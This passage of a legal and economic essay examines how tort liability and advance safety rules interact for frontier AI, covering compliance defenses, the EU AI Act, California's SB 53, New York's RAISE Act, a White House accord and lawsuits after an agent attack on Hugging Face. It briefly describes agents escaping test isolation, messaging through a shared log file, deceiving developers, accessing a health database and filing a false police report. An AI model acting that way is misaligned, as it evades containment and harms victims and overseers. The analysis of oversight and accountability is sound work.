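In *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (2000), the economist Patrick Schmitz showed that combining the two can be best when injurers differ in wealth. A developer with $100 billion has a strong reason to avoid a $1 billion accident, but a start-up with $10 million has very little, because it can't pay more than it has. Liability can govern the rich developer's behavior, and a minimum safety standard can restrain the start-up.

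A rule alone would also work if the regulator knew the right level of care and could enforce it cheaply. Schmitz's argument is therefore most useful where the regulator can specify only basic precautions and richer companies have the staff to work out the rest. The argument does not help with a disaster that even the richest developer could not pay for.

### Using a rule in a lawsuit

Advance rules also change what a victim has to prove. In most American states, a company is negligent if it broke a safety law without an excuse and the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident to that kind of person. Other states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence. Suppose a law requires developers to isolate agents during testing, a developer fails to isolate them, and the agents break into a hospital's computers. The hospital has to prove that the agents were not isolated, which an expert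 can establish from the network's configuration, and that isolation would have stopped them. It doesn't have to prove that a reasonable company would have expected the attack.

This removes much of the difficulty that unpredictable behavior causes in negligence cases, but the rule-maker's foresight still matters. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a storm washed sheep off the deck of a ship that lacked the pens required by statute. Pens would have saved the sheep, but their owner lost his case against the shipowner because Parliament had required the pens to stop disease from spreading. Similarly, a law that required isolation only to prevent the theft of models might not help the hospital. Legislators who expect surprises can reduce this problem by stating a rule's purpose broadly.

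The European Union's Product Liability Directive similarly links safety rules to liability by presuming that a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage.

Reporting duties help victims too. A report of one incident can show that the next was foreseeable, and a log kept for a regulator may be the only record of what an agent did. But companies may write less down, or define incidents narrowly, if every report could become evidence against them. American aviation law addresses this problem by separating facts from conclusions. A court hearing a damages claim can use crash investigators' factual reports, but not the National Transportation Safety Board's finding of what probably caused the crash. A similar rule for AI would let victims see the logs while leaving engineers free to speculate about what went wrong.

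### The compliance defense

A developer that followed the rules can still be held liable in American courts. Van der Merwe and colleagues explained that courts by default treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but let the victim argue that the rules required too little. A compliance defense is a rule that shields a defendant from liability, wholly or partly, because it complied.

Suppose a regulator requires developers to isolate agents under test and lists the network connections they must close. A developer closes them all, but its engineers later notice that the agents can also pass messages through a shared log file, which nobody had thought of when the rule was written. Repairing this would cost $5 million and prevent $12 million of expected harm. The developer will make the repair if it is fully liable, but not if complying with the rule is a complete defense, because it would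 then pay nothing for the harm. It would also have had no financial reason to look for the problem. A complete defense therefore removes the incentive to find and fix dangers that the regulator missed, and there are likely to be more of these when AI is harder to predict.

From 1996 to 2024, Michigan gave drug companies a nearly full defense against liability. A company could not be liable for harm from a drug that the FDA had approved and that complied with its approval, unless the company had bribed the agency or withheld information that would have changed the decision. When Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks, patients in other states could sue, but Michigan's law blocked most claims by patients there. The exception for withheld information gave companies a reason to report what they knew but no reason to find out more.

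Federal preemption can have the same effect nationally. Congress can override state law, including the tort law under which most victims sue, and it may do so expressly or by passing a law that state claims would obstruct. The Supreme Court's decisions on medical products show how much can depend on the details:

- In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient could sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared because it resembled an older one. Such a review took about 20 hours.
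- In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient could not sue over the design of a heart catheter that had gone through full approval, which took about 1,200 hours.
- In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who had lost an arm after an injection could sue over a drug's warning label, although the FDA had approved it. Congress had not expressly preempted such claims for drugs.

In *Riegel*, the Court gave one of the better arguments for a compliance defense, which is that a jury sees the person a design injured but not the patients it helped, while a regulator has to consider both. The best argument against the defense comes from *Wyeth*, where the Court noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor about 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits uncovered hazards the agency did not know about.

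Both arguments can be right about different risks, which supports a partial defense. If a regulator has examined a danger closely and decided how much care is appropriate, a second judgment by a jury may add little except uncertainty, and it may push developers into the wasteful extra care shown in the second row of the negligence table. If nobody examined the danger, a court has no regulatory judgment to defer to. A statute could therefore limit the defense to risks that the approval documents discuss, and require that the developer disclosed what it knew about them.

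Other partial defenses reduce what a compliant developer owes. If the developer in the log-file example still had to pay a share k of the damages, it would make the repair as long as

k × $12 million > $5 million

so k has to be above about 42%. A legislature could also protect compliant developers only from punitive damages, or make courts presume that they were careful until the victim proves otherwise. These versions are easier to apply than a defense limited to examined risks, because nobody has to argue over whether an approval covered a particular danger. But they also give some protection against risks that the regulator never considered.

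### The mixed regimes that exist for AI

By December 2026, several governments had adopted advance rules for the most capable models alongside their ordinary liability law. Most of the rules require developers to assess, document and report risks, and none sets up a general license for advanced models.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for developers of the most capable models | Largest fine |
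|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models apply; most high-risk rules postponed | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
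| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay also weakens liability, because until those duties apply, victims cannot use a breach of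 them to invoke the Product Liability Directive's presumption that a product is defective.

Complying with the AI Act protects a manufacturer from liability under that directive only if the Act's requirements caused the defect, and a requirement to test or document a system will rarely cause one. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, which is why some members of the European Parliament wanted a new liability law to cover experiments.

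California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer writes its own safety framework, but must then follow it and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This approach suits a regulator that knows less than the companies do, but it also makes a vague framework easier to obey than a specific one.

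SB 53 imposes a limited duty to report critical incidents. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but an attack that injures nobody, like the one on Hugging Face, counts only in special cases, such as when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a victim would have to sue to obtain the developer's documents.

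New York's legislature originally passed a stronger law, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version dropped that prohibition and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

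The fines are small for the largest companies. Anthropic's 2026 revenue is roughly $120 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals about twelve minutes of revenue. Neither state makes compliance a defense to ordinary lawsuits, so developers still risk damages, which may often be the stronger incentive. Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 316, has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, which is the crudest defense based on unpredictability, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

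**The White House Accord.** Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, which is part of SpaceX, signed this two-page agreement with President Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The companies also agreed to ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

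The agreement originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

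Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duty, so it is not strictly an advance rule, but it could still affect lawsuits. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and courts often look at an industry's practices when they decide what reasonable care requires. If an auditor warns a company that its controls are failing and the company releases a model anyway, it will have trouble arguing later that the harm was unforeseeable. The accord could therefore give victims evidence, as long as auditors write down their findings and courts can obtain them.

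### Bills in Congress

Besides the approval bills proposed in 2026, two bills introduced in 2025 would change liability in nearly opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products, settling the question, still open in American courts, of whether software is a product. Victims could sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings, and states could keep stronger protections. The bill would not require approval before release.

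Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would create a safe harbor, which protects companies from liability if they meet stated conditions. The act would apply to AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. A developer would be immune from lawsuits over the AI's errors if it published documentation of the model's design and limits, and updated it within 30 days of discovering a new way the model fails. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

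The 30-day condition is a sensible response to unpredictability because the developer must disclose more as it learns more. But a developer might keep its immunity by disclosing a newly discovered failure without fixing it. The doctor would then have to work around the problem, or pay if a patient was hurt. That may be reasonable when the doctor can easily spot the error, but it is a poor arrangement when only the developer can prevent it.

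In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, but an executive order cannot itself override a state statute. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had "stopped short of regulating the technology" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

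### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco within four days of each other test how much existing law can do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face. He had opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The subpoena let the state demand documents before it sued, which a private victim usually cannot do.

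The complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing its models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a statement in which Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and one of 80 known incidents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he also considers it "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices.

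Bonta describes the danger generally, as what happens when a company runs powerful hacking agents without proper containment, so his claim doesn't require anyone to have predicted the message board or the choice of target. One of METR's investigators found the attack surprising, and OpenAI could use that to argue for a narrower description of the danger. The 80 incidents would help the state if OpenAI knew about many of them before July, but much less if it discovered most of them afterwards.

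OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and fix the problem. He added that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab." If OpenAI was doing what all its competitors did, a court may find its care reasonable. But if every major lab had noticed the problem before the attack, the harm was easier to foresee. American courts have also refused to accept an industry's common practice as reasonable care when that practice was too lax. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tug owners provided radios at the time.

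The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to the Associated Press's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something that belongs to the community, such as its health or safety, and a court can order the defendant to end it. The claim can therefore lead to rules for future conduct as well as payment for past conduct. The claim may still depend on what OpenAI knew. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order that paint companies pay to remove lead paint from houses, but it required proof that the companies had known of the hazard when they promoted the paint.

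The allegation about misleading statements is less affected by the agents' unpredictability than the others are. A court decides it by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew, without having to establish what the agents were likely to do.

If compliance with SB 53 were a complete defense, the state might have had no claim over the attack itself. SB 53 was already in force in July, but it does not tell developers how to isolate agents. A developer could have obeyed it and still started thousands of agents without checking their isolation, unless its own published framework promised such a check.

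### The lawsuit to stop development

On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models, and they are not seeking damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and the development of superintelligence.

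The nonprofits accept premise 1 but draw the opposite conclusion. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they describe the models as black boxes that the companies do not fully understand and cannot reliably control, and argue that the companies therefore cannot protect the public. They cite recent incidents, such as an agent's access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also cite the companies' own warnings, including an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that the future with AI goes very badly.

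This is a liability statute used as an advance rule. Before the worst harm occurs, the judge would have to decide what risk is acceptable and say what evidence could justify lifting the order. A licensing agency would face the same questions with a technical staff, published standards and the power to inspect, whereas the judge would have expert witnesses chosen by the parties.

No defendant had filed a response by November 13, but the two lawsuits may lead OpenAI to make different arguments. In the California case, it would help OpenAI to show that nobody could have foreseen what the agents did, while in the nonprofits' case it would help to show that the company understands its models well enough to control them. OpenAI could reconcile these positions by saying that it has learned a lot since July, but California and the nonprofits can each quote what it tells the other court.

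The nonprofits face obstacles that have little to do with AI. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is difficult when most of the feared harm has not happened. California judges may also decline to issue orders that would require them to make complex economic policy or take over an agency's work.

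The companies could also raise a kind of compliance defense. In 1999, the California Supreme Court held that the Unfair Competition Law cannot be used against conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. A developer might argue that SB 53 permits the development of frontier models by regulating how companies do it. The same decision makes that argument doubtful, because it distinguished permitting an activity from merely failing to forbid it.
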